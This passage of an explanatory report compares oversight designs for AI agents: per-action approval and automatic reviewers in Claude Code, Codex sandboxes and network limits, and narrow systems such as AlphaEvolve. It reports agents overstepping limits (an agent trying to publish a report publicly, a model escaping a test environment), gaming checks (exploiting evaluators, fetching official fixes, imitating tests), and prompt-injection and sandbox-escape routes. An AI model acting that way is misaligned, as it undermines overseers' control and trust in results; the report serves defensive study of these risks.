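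The steps people took to avoid the prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% had rules allowing any command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. It also reports that 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Many people who nominally used per-action approval had therefore already given up much of it.

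In the February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Claude's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes in October 2025. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic suspected that users' growing trust had contributed as well as better models.

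Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the two kinds of supervision protect against different problems. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. An interruption can redirect a project that is going wrong, but it often comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file.

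Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

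These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for all sessions. The two modes were also used by different people for different work. The ratio would change if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. Some manual sessions may also have included standing permissions, which let some actions run without a prompt. The comparison supports the claim that manual mode, as people actually used it, was not safer, but it is weaker evidence about a user who read every prompt.

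### What approval costs

Prompts take the user's attention, and the agent does nothing until somebody answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software practitioner who felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool: "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who checked most of the agent's actions because it so often departed from the request, and who found that this process took several times longer than doing the work alone. Such a user is probably worse off with an agent that needs approval for every action than with no agent.

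The only large productivity figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a project).

Part of the 25% may reflect who chose auto mode. Enterprise customers had to opt in, and those who did were probably already comfortable delegating. In the February study, automatic approval became more common with experience, and experienced users may submit more code in any mode. People who chose auto mode may also do different work, since long, well-defined tasks suit an agent that runs alone and tend to end in a pull request. Anthropic does not report adjusting for experience or type of work.

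The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because many people in the comparison group had presumably written broad allow rules or were bypassing the prompts, so they were not approving every action. A team that strictly enforced per-action approval might lose more than the comparison suggests.

If the 25% were entirely an effect of auto mode, manual approval would deliver 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the automatic reviewer's output. Its retained benefit would be lower, because that measure subtracts what a chat assistant can already do. Suppose that a chat user produces half as much as somebody with a manually approved agent. With auto mode standing in for the full agent,

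R = (1 − 0.5) / (1.25 − 0.5) = 0.67

The chat figure is invented, and pull requests are a poor measure of useful output per hour of human time, so the calculation suggests only that manual approval may keep well over half of the gain while a person is at the keyboard.

That condition matters a lot for research. The self-driving company Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic names, uses auto mode for overnight research agents that repeatedly try to improve a test score and have code ready for review by morning. With per-action approval, such an agent would stop at its first prompt and wait until someone was awake to answer it. Per-action approval therefore reduces an agent's value more when the agent could usefully work alone for longer.

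### Would a careful expert do better?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. It also designed the experiment with the 1,053 testers. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a file, and each person faced only one dangerous command. The result is therefore little evidence about experts who slow down before changing an important system. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

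An independent experiment gives a much better picture of human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 American adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these seven. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed and many may have welcomed. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68%.

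Several differences could explain why people did much better in Yan's study than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. More than a third of Yan's prompts concerned an action the user had not asked for, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. The session was also short, with people spending about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that rate, a task with 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes, though shell commands would probably take longer to understand.

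A second group in the same experiment received prompts only for actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the other eleven, so people had ten decisions to make instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the first group, and approved the rest even though the model had flagged them. Their total time fell only to 120 seconds. Claude Code's reviewer avoids some of these mistaken approvals because it usually sends a block back to the agent instead of asking the user to overrule it.

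Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants in a third group chose in advance whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. Yan found that they set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the other two groups.

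Yan's participants were not programmers, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers, although they reviewed finished code rather than approving commands. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, and the agent's code for two of them contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). Beginners fixed 16.7% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but only seven participants were advanced. How often participants delegated work to agents made no detectable difference to how many defects they fixed.

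Careful review also took longer, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They rarely realized when they had missed the defect, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem in studies of an agent that operates a computer. A clearer display of the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

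Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because the heaviest users hear about more incidents.

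People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test should have attracted this closer attention, but most testers approved them. Either the testers cared less about the test than people do about their own projects, or developers overestimate how carefully they read.

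The automatic reviewer very probably protects better than a person who approves prompts hurriedly, as many people appear to have done. It is unclear whether it protects better than a careful expert, because none of these studies compared the two on the same risky commands in the expert's own project. The 57% for advanced programmers is well below the reviewer's 89%, but the programmers were looking for subtle defects in code, which are harder to spot than plainly dangerous commands.

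### Approving plans instead of actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Most of the rejected plans are probably requests for changes, since the user declines a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to do differently. But people who ask for changes that often must be reading at least part of the plan.

A plan also addresses the problems developers most often step in to correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who supervise mostly during planning, when they state both what the agent should build and what it should leave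 alone. Some have several agents draft a plan and use their disagreements to find weak assumptions.

It is less clear whether this produces better work. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent, both with and without a planning stage. During planning, the agent asked clarifying questions and the user could edit its plan before work began. Participants needed fewer corrections afterwards and preferred working this way, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different. A planning stage may make supervision more pleasant without improving the result, at least for small spreadsheet projects where the user can easily see and fix mistakes. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released the planning feature in Excel.

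*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The agent may also drift from the plan. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

Some dangerous actions could not have appeared in any plan because the agent improvised them when something went wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A person reviewing the plan would have had no reason to reject the internal upload. The automatic reviewer blocked the public upload and asked the user what to do next.

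Plan approval therefore works best alongside another check on the agent's actions, and Claude Code now combines the two. When a user accepts a plan, the first menu option starts the work in auto mode, where a second model monitors the agent's actions. Another option keeps manual approval for each edit. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the combination of plan approval and auto mode with either check alone.

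In research, a plan is also easier to judge than a command. A prompt asking permission to run a training script reveals almost nothing about the experiment, whereas a plan can state which data the agent will use, what it will compare and how it will score the result. The sycophancy researcher could notice a missing control group before using any computing time. She could not tell from the plan whether the agent would later build training data that imitated the test, as some agents in the study by Chen and colleagues did. To catch that, she would have to review the work after it had started, which is the purpose of checkpoints in longer research projects.

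## Code runs in a closed environment without internet: OpenAI's Codex

In a sandbox, the computer's operating system blocks certain actions, however harmless they look, and the agent can do everything else without asking. Unlike permission prompts and plan reviews, this protection doesn't depend on someone judging each request correctly. OpenAI's Codex works this way by default and stops only when it needs to use the network or edit files outside the project folder. Most figures on this design cover software work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, while the best comparison of research with and without the internet comes from mathematics.

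### What the operating system enforces

When Codex is used on a laptop, the language model runs on OpenAI's servers, and a program on the laptop carries out the commands the model proposes. The sandbox restricts only those commands. Even when "offline", Codex exchanges text with OpenAI, including the contents of files it reads, but the code it runs cannot access the internet.

Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, gives an account of the mechanism from inside the OpenAI team that built it. The operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program that the command starts inherits them. Suppose the researcher studying sycophancy has Codex run a training script:

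1. Codex has the operating system start the script inside the sandbox.
2. The script reads the training examples. This works, because Codex can read almost any file that the user can.
3. It saves the retrained model in the project folder, which also works.
4. It tries to save a second copy among the researcher's personal documents. The operating system refuses, because that folder is not on the list of writable ones.
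5. It starts a separate program to upload the scores to a website. That program has the same limits as the script, so it cannot connect.
6. Codex reads the error message and either does without the upload or asks to run the command outside the sandbox.

A few places inside the project folder also stay read-only. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of Git hooks, small programs that the version-control tool Git runs automatically. If Codex could edit one, it could plant a command that would later run with the user's full permissions. Codex's own settings are read-only for a similar reason.

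Codex's first Windows prototype tried to block the network by changing settings that programs normally check before connecting, so that their traffic went to a dead address. This stopped ordinary tools, but any program could ignore the settings and connect directly. Wiesen considered this too risky, and the current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows user account whose outgoing traffic the firewall blocks. The user needs administrator rights to set this up.

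### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a similar sandbox for Claude Code, argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. With only file limits, an agent that has obeyed a malicious instruction could read the user's login keys and upload them. With only network limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files elsewhere on the computer. For example, it could add a command to the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and that command would then run outside the sandbox with network access.

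The network limit matters even more because both companies let sandboxed commands read many files outside the project. According to OpenAI, compilers and other tools depend on files all over the computer, so restricting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. But this access may also include files containing access keys. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists login keys and cloud credentials among the files that Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read by default. A user who opens the network for convenience may therefore be removing the only barrier between those keys and the internet.

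Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default, and when a user turns it on, it covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. The agent may still be able to fetch pages from a website that is not on the list of addresses its shell commands can reach.

### Two phases in the cloud, one switch on a laptop

Codex can also work in a container on OpenAI's computers, which keeps it away from the user's own machine altogether. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes what happens to a task there:

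1. Codex creates the container and copies the project into it.
2. A setup script installs the necessary software. It has internet access and can use stored secrets, such as the password to a company's private package server.
3. Codex removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, switches off the internet.
4. The agent edits the code, runs it and checks the result.
5. The user sees the agent's answer and a list of every changed line, and can turn the changes into a pull request.

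The agent never has the secrets and an internet connection at the same time, and by default it has neither. This arrangement protects only what the user has stored as a secret. Ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task, so the agent can still see an access key stored in one.

Users can give the agent limited internet access by listing the domains it may reach. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the danger of such access with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub. The description includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but actually sends the project's latest change to a stranger's server, and Codex runs it. If the list had contained only GitHub, Codex could have read the description, but the upload would have failed. Users can also restrict the agent to requests that only retrieve data. This would also stop the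 upload, but a program could still leak a short secret by including it in the address of a page it requests.

On a laptop, the user can turn on network access for all commands, but web search works without it. By default, search uses an index of pages that OpenAI has stored, so the agent can look up how a software library works without contacting the library's website. This makes the agent less likely to read a page where someone has just planted malicious instructions, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. If a user gives Codex full access to the computer, search switches to live pages by default.

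OpenAI sets stricter limits on its own staff's use of Codex. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), Codex may contact some network destinations freely and others never, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example allows OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login page, and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. Web search must use stored pages, and individual employees cannot override the ban on full access. Some common commands, such as those that display a pull request or a computing cluster's logs, may run outside the sandbox without approval. The company also records which connections its network controls allow or deny, and a separate AI agent uses those records to investigate security alerts.

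The approval category makes such a policy workable because no administrator can list every useful address in advance. But it also brings back the prompts that a sandbox is supposed to avoid.

### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues reported on 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. For the other 720, Codex asked to leave the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

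The table compares the number of human decisions under each arrangement. The last column assumes eight seconds per decision, roughly the average in Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant.

| Arrangement | Human decisions per 10,000 actions | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of literally every action | 10,000 | 22 hours |
| Sandbox, with a person approving exits | 720 | 96 minutes |
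| Sandbox, with an automatic reviewer | 3 | 24 seconds |
| Full access | 0 | none |

The first row is an upper limit, because even strict approval modes usually let an agent read files freely. The sandbox removes most of the decisions, but a person would still have to answer a prompt about once every 14 actions, so an overnight experiment would probably stop within minutes. With the reviewer, a person has to step in about once every 3,300 actions. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. They estimate that, in general, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with the reviewer than with manual approval.

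These numbers measure interruptions and tell us little about safety, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions should have been denied. OpenAI tested safety separately with artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for instance by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional misses were not serious. They also found that people and other models could sometimes trick the reviewer into approving a command. The reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI has since replaced, and stronger models did better in the company's tests.

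In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 92.8% of Codex actions that stayed inside the sandbox, because many of those actions, such as reading a file, might never have caused a prompt. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, an 84% reduction would cut the time spent on approvals from 50 minutes to eight. Neither company has published a measurement of how much more work people complete with a sandbox than with prompts alone.

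A sandbox that is too restrictive can also make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access, or write rules that let whole categories of commands run outside the sandbox. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had exempted every command beginning with "python", as many Claude Code users did. One had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself without a sandbox.

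### What a researcher needs from the network

A machine-learning researcher usually needs things from outside the project folder, while a programmer fixing a bug often doesn't. The sycophancy experiment needs software packages for training, a small language model to retrain, and a set of questions and answers, all of which normally come from the internet. It may also need recent papers, a rented graphics processor, and access to a second model that grades the answers.

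A researcher can put packages, data and models in the sandbox beforehand, but has to know what the agent will need. OpenAI offers a list of about 70 domains that software projects commonly need, including the main sites for Python packages. Researchers have to add Hugging Face, the most widely used site for downloading open models and datasets, and arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, by hand.

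In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has to improve a language model's score on a test in ten hours using one high-end graphics processor. The agent has internet access but gets no training data or starter code, so it has to decide which data to find or create. To run the same task offline, a person would have to choose a collection of datasets first, making one of the main research decisions meant for the agent.

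Without internet access, recent papers are easier to replace than rented computing, because a stored search index can cover most of what an agent needs to read. An agent on a laptop has to send its training job to another machine, and if the sandbox allows that connection, data can also leave through it. The sandbox can instead run on the machine with the graphics processor, but this works only if one such machine is enough.

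### Opening the network before the experiment

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, adapted the two-phase idea to research. Their system is a group of agents that takes an idea through a literature search, experiments and a written paper. The experiments run in a container whose network access changes in three phases:

- While the container installs software, the network is on.
- While it fetches data, the network is still on.
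- Before the experiment script starts, firewall rules inside the container switch the network off.

The last step is meant to stop the code from leaking results, and from downloading someone else's results and reporting them as its own. Copying results in this way would be a research failure even if no secret left the container.

Liu and colleagues also reduce how much the agents have to download by including more than 80 scientific packages and read-only copies of several standard image datasets in the container. The agents search the literature in a separate, earlier stage, so cutting off the experiment's internet access does not prevent them from reading papers. Users can instead set the network to be always on, always off, or available only for installing packages.

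Each experiment gets a new container that goes through the phases again, so if a run fails because a package is missing, the next attempt can install it. An agent in Codex's cloud, by contrast, has to work with what the setup script installed unless the user has given it internet access. But Codex's setup script finishes before the agent starts, whereas the research agents' plans determine what their containers download. A research agent could therefore try to fetch a finished answer by presenting the download as data collection.

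The experiments are also small. Each machine-learning topic in the system's main benchmark had to run in under ten minutes on a single processor core, and the container's default time limit is five to ten minutes. At that scale, it is easy to prepare everything in advance. Retraining a large model over several days would require far bigger downloads and possibly a connection to other machines during the run.

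### The same tasks with and without the internet

The most informative test of what research agents lose offline uses mathematical proofs. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked their agent to prove 51 results from published papers, mostly in the mathematics of optimization. They ran the same system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, with three levels of access to the literature. A second model graded the proofs against a hidden list of required steps.

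| Access | Proof score | Complete proofs, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.3 | 18 |
| Stored abstracts of earlier papers | 75.2 | 20 |
| Live web | 80.8 | 29 |

The offline agent earned 87% of the live agent's score but completed only 62% as many proofs. Access to abstracts added two proofs, which could easily be chance with 51 tasks. Live web access made a larger difference, but Miao and colleagues warn that the web can include the published solutions, so the agent may have copied some of its nine additional proofs.

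Miao and colleagues also gave the same model a single direct prompt, which produced 11 complete proofs. If this prompt stands in for a chat assistant, and each design takes the same human time, the offline agent's retained benefit is (18 − 11) / (29 − 11), or about 0.39. If the full agent is instead the one with stored abstracts, which could not look up the solutions, the retained benefit is (18 − 11) / (20 − 11), or about 0.78. Both figures are rough because a mathematician would get more from a chat assistant by asking follow-up questions, and because the direct prompt had access to the abstracts while the offline agent did not.

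An open problem has no published proof to find, so the agent with stored abstracts is the better comparison. But researchers often do not know whether somebody has already solved their problem, and then finding the solution online is a real benefit.

Comparisons in software have the same problem. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested coding agents on bugs that the original developers had already fixed. When agents running on DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access, they looked up the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so the benefit of network access also depends heavily on how a model tends to use it. The study discarded all these results and began enforcing the ban through the network itself instead of through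 instructions.

*DoGBench* (2026), which had agents write software documentation offline, suggests that the lack of internet does little harm to agents' legitimate work. It examined 683 runs on tasks that no agent had completed acceptably. In 73 of them the agent tried to use the network and failed, mostly to install something or check its work. The agent needed outside information for a correct answer in only ten of these. The true number could be higher, because agents that knew they were offline may not have tried. In an earlier pilot with web access, the agent retrieved the finished documentation it was supposed to write in 26 of 85 runs.

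Agents may also need less new software than their designers expect. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents worked on SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. The researchers wanted to stop the agents from looking up answers but left the underlying network connection open so that the agents could install packages. None tried to install any, and the researchers concluded that they should have cut the network completely.

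For ordinary online tasks, a search tool may provide most of what a full browser does. *EverydayBench* (2026) ran Codex on 25 tasks, such as comparing products and following citations between papers. Codex passed eight (32%) both with search alone and with full control of a browser. The sample is small, and search alone is not the same as being offline, but the result supports Codex's practice of keeping search available while blocking other connections.

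No comparable test seems to exist for large machine-learning projects. The closest is the single run by Chen and colleagues in which removing internet access did not detectably harm the sycophancy agents' performance. Those agents already had training software, a model and a test on their machine. This fits the other studies, in which agents working on a well-defined task lose little without internet access if the sandbox already contains what they need. An agent that has to find its own data would presumably lose much more.

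### What can still go wrong

A closed network prevents several of the most dangerous actions an agent could take. Code inside the sandbox cannot upload private data, publish a report, attack another computer or download malicious software. Each outside service that the code is allowed to contact weakens this protection. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a package service it was allowed to contact.

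An agent can also reach outside the closed environment through connected apps, for example by sending email, even if its commands have no network access. Codex asks for approval before using an app tool labelled as having side effects, so this safeguard depends partly on how the app's developer labels the tool.

The sandbox does little to prevent harm inside the project folder. An agent can overwrite a week's data, although the read-only version history should preserve anything the user had already saved in Git. It can also leave something that causes harm later. OpenAI describes an agent that inserts malicious code into the project's copy of Prettier, a tool that formats code. Git usually ignores Prettier's folder, so the change might not appear in the list of edits. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save would run the malicious code outside the sandbox.

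Research creates more of these delayed risks because its purpose is to produce something that people will use outside the sandbox. The sycophancy researcher will copy the retrained model out and may share it. If the agent trained the model on data that imitated the test, the model will look better than it is wherever people use it. *AutoResearchClaw* guards against one form of this problem by keeping the scoring code read-only, so an agent cannot change how its results are measured, though it can still choose a misleading experiment.

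The automatic reviewer does not fill these gaps, because it checks only requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, it did not check 9,280 of the 10,000 actions. They warn that the reviewer should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage without asking to leave the sandbox. They recommend separate monitoring for scheming, including monitoring of the reasoning a model writes as it works.

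## A few fixed tools: AlphaEvolve and other narrow research systems

An agent with a bounded tool set has no tool for uploading a file, whereas an agent in a sandbox can run code that attempts the upload, and the operating system has to block it. If the sycophancy researcher's agent could only submit training data, start a training run and read the score, it would have no way to search her documents, install a package or rewrite the test.

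How general each tool is matters more than how many there are, and a tool set limits what an agent can do only if every tool in it is narrow. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) removed every tool from two coding agents except one that runs code. Their pass rates did not change, because an agent that can run any code can rebuild most of the missing tools.

The evidence on narrow research systems comes mainly from mathematics, algorithm design and early-stage biomedicine, but the best measurements of the drawbacks of narrow tool use come from office tasks.

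### How AlphaEvolve works

In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, the language model has essentially one operation, which is to propose changes to a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs without human decisions once the user has set it up:

1. The user writes a simple starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, a separate program that scores any candidate.
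2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier candidates from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and has the evaluator score it.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, so the search does not settle too early on one approach. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger model occasionally adds better ones. Easy tests eliminate weak programs before the longer tests, which can take around 100 hours of computing per program.

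For most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an answer rather than output one directly. Each program might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer so far, so one slow call to the language model can set off millions of fast trials.

The model never issues commands directly, but a computer runs the code it writes. That code could open a network connection, and the narrow interface would not prevent it, so a system with a bounded tool set still needs a sandbox if the model can write code. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, runs its candidate programs in one.

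### Results in mathematics and computing

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

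AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The reduction compounds when a computer splits large matrices into blocks and applies the method repeatedly. For *n* × *n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.792 (the logarithm of 48 to base 4) instead of 2.807.

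Google also used AlphaEvolve to decide which machine in its data centres should run each job. A machine that runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory wastes that memory. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores each machine able to take the job, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the same fraction for memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use similar fractions of both resources. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would use half of the free cores and leave most of the memory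 stranded.

According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Its narrow role makes it fairly safe to use. Google's scheduler has already checked that every candidate machine can run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Engineers can also read the whole formula in a minute.

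AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI processors, though other design software later found the same improvement independently. Its work on kernels, the small programs that carry out the heaviest calculations on those processors, mattered more. AlphaEvolve sped up a Gemini training kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up a kernel for the attention calculation in language models by 32%, and human experts confirmed that the new version was correct for all possible inputs.

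The kernel work gives a rough idea of how much human time AlphaEvolve saves. Novikov and colleagues write that it replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, says it replaced weeks of engineering. Either saving is large, but nobody gave the same job to an unrestricted agent, so we can't calculate how much of a full agent's gain AlphaEvolve achieves.

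In one test, Novikov and colleagues repeatedly gave the model the same starting program without showing it earlier attempts, much as a person might ask a chat assistant for many separate suggestions. The model did significantly worse this way than with the full AlphaEvolve loop on both problems they tried. Most of the value therefore seems to depend on automatic scoring and feedback, which AlphaEvolve provides without a general command line.

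### AlphaEvolve and its successors in 2026

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI processors, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In another project, it helped a model find workable solutions to over 88% of electricity-grid problems, up from 14%. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

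Several open-source versions also exist. *CodeEvolve* matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the design does not depend on Google's models or computers.

People can deserve much of the credit for a result obtained with AlphaEvolve. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the theoretical upper limit on the exponent for very large matrices from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers first reformulated the optimization problem and designed a new way to solve it, which produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined their method and produced the other 40%.

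### What the user has to supply

With a narrow system, people do much of their work at the beginning. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and usually set each one up within a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, reports that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the score until AlphaEvolve moved towards valid solutions. Setup is probably faster when the user already knows exactly what a good answer looks like.

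Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, they asked it to construct the smallest possible point set of a certain kind, and its result was much larger than the best known. They ran it again, adding only that a set of a specific smaller size was possible. It began making rapid progress almost immediately and eventually matched that size.

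This preparation takes a lot of work up front, similar to the fixed cost F in Yang and Ma's model. It makes sense for a kernel that thousands of processors will run for months, or for a family of similar mathematical problems that can share an evaluator. For a single quick experiment, writing a reliable evaluator could take longer than the experiment itself.

Evaluators also have to be hard to exploit, because the system searches for high scores. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. For example, if a problem requires a function that never goes below zero but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a candidate can go below zero between those points and still pass. A bounded tool set prevents an agent from editing the evaluator, but not from exploiting flaws like this one.

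### Co-Scientist proposes and people experiment

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose solutions a computer can score, and Novikov and colleagues say that this rules out research requiring manual experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow system from Google for such research. Co-Scientist searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and suggests how to test them, but people choose and run the experiments.

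A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. Some of its agents generate hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that compares pairs of hypotheses in simulated debates. Winners gain rating points, as in chess, and another agent combines or refines the strongest ideas. The tournament substitutes for AlphaEvolve's evaluator, but it measures only which ideas the models rate as more convincing.

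Co-Scientist did less well with human judges than in the tournament. Experts ranked its outputs against those of three ordinary models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. With only 11 goals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The laboratory results are more informative. Most concern acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, for which Co-Scientist suggested new uses for existing compounds:

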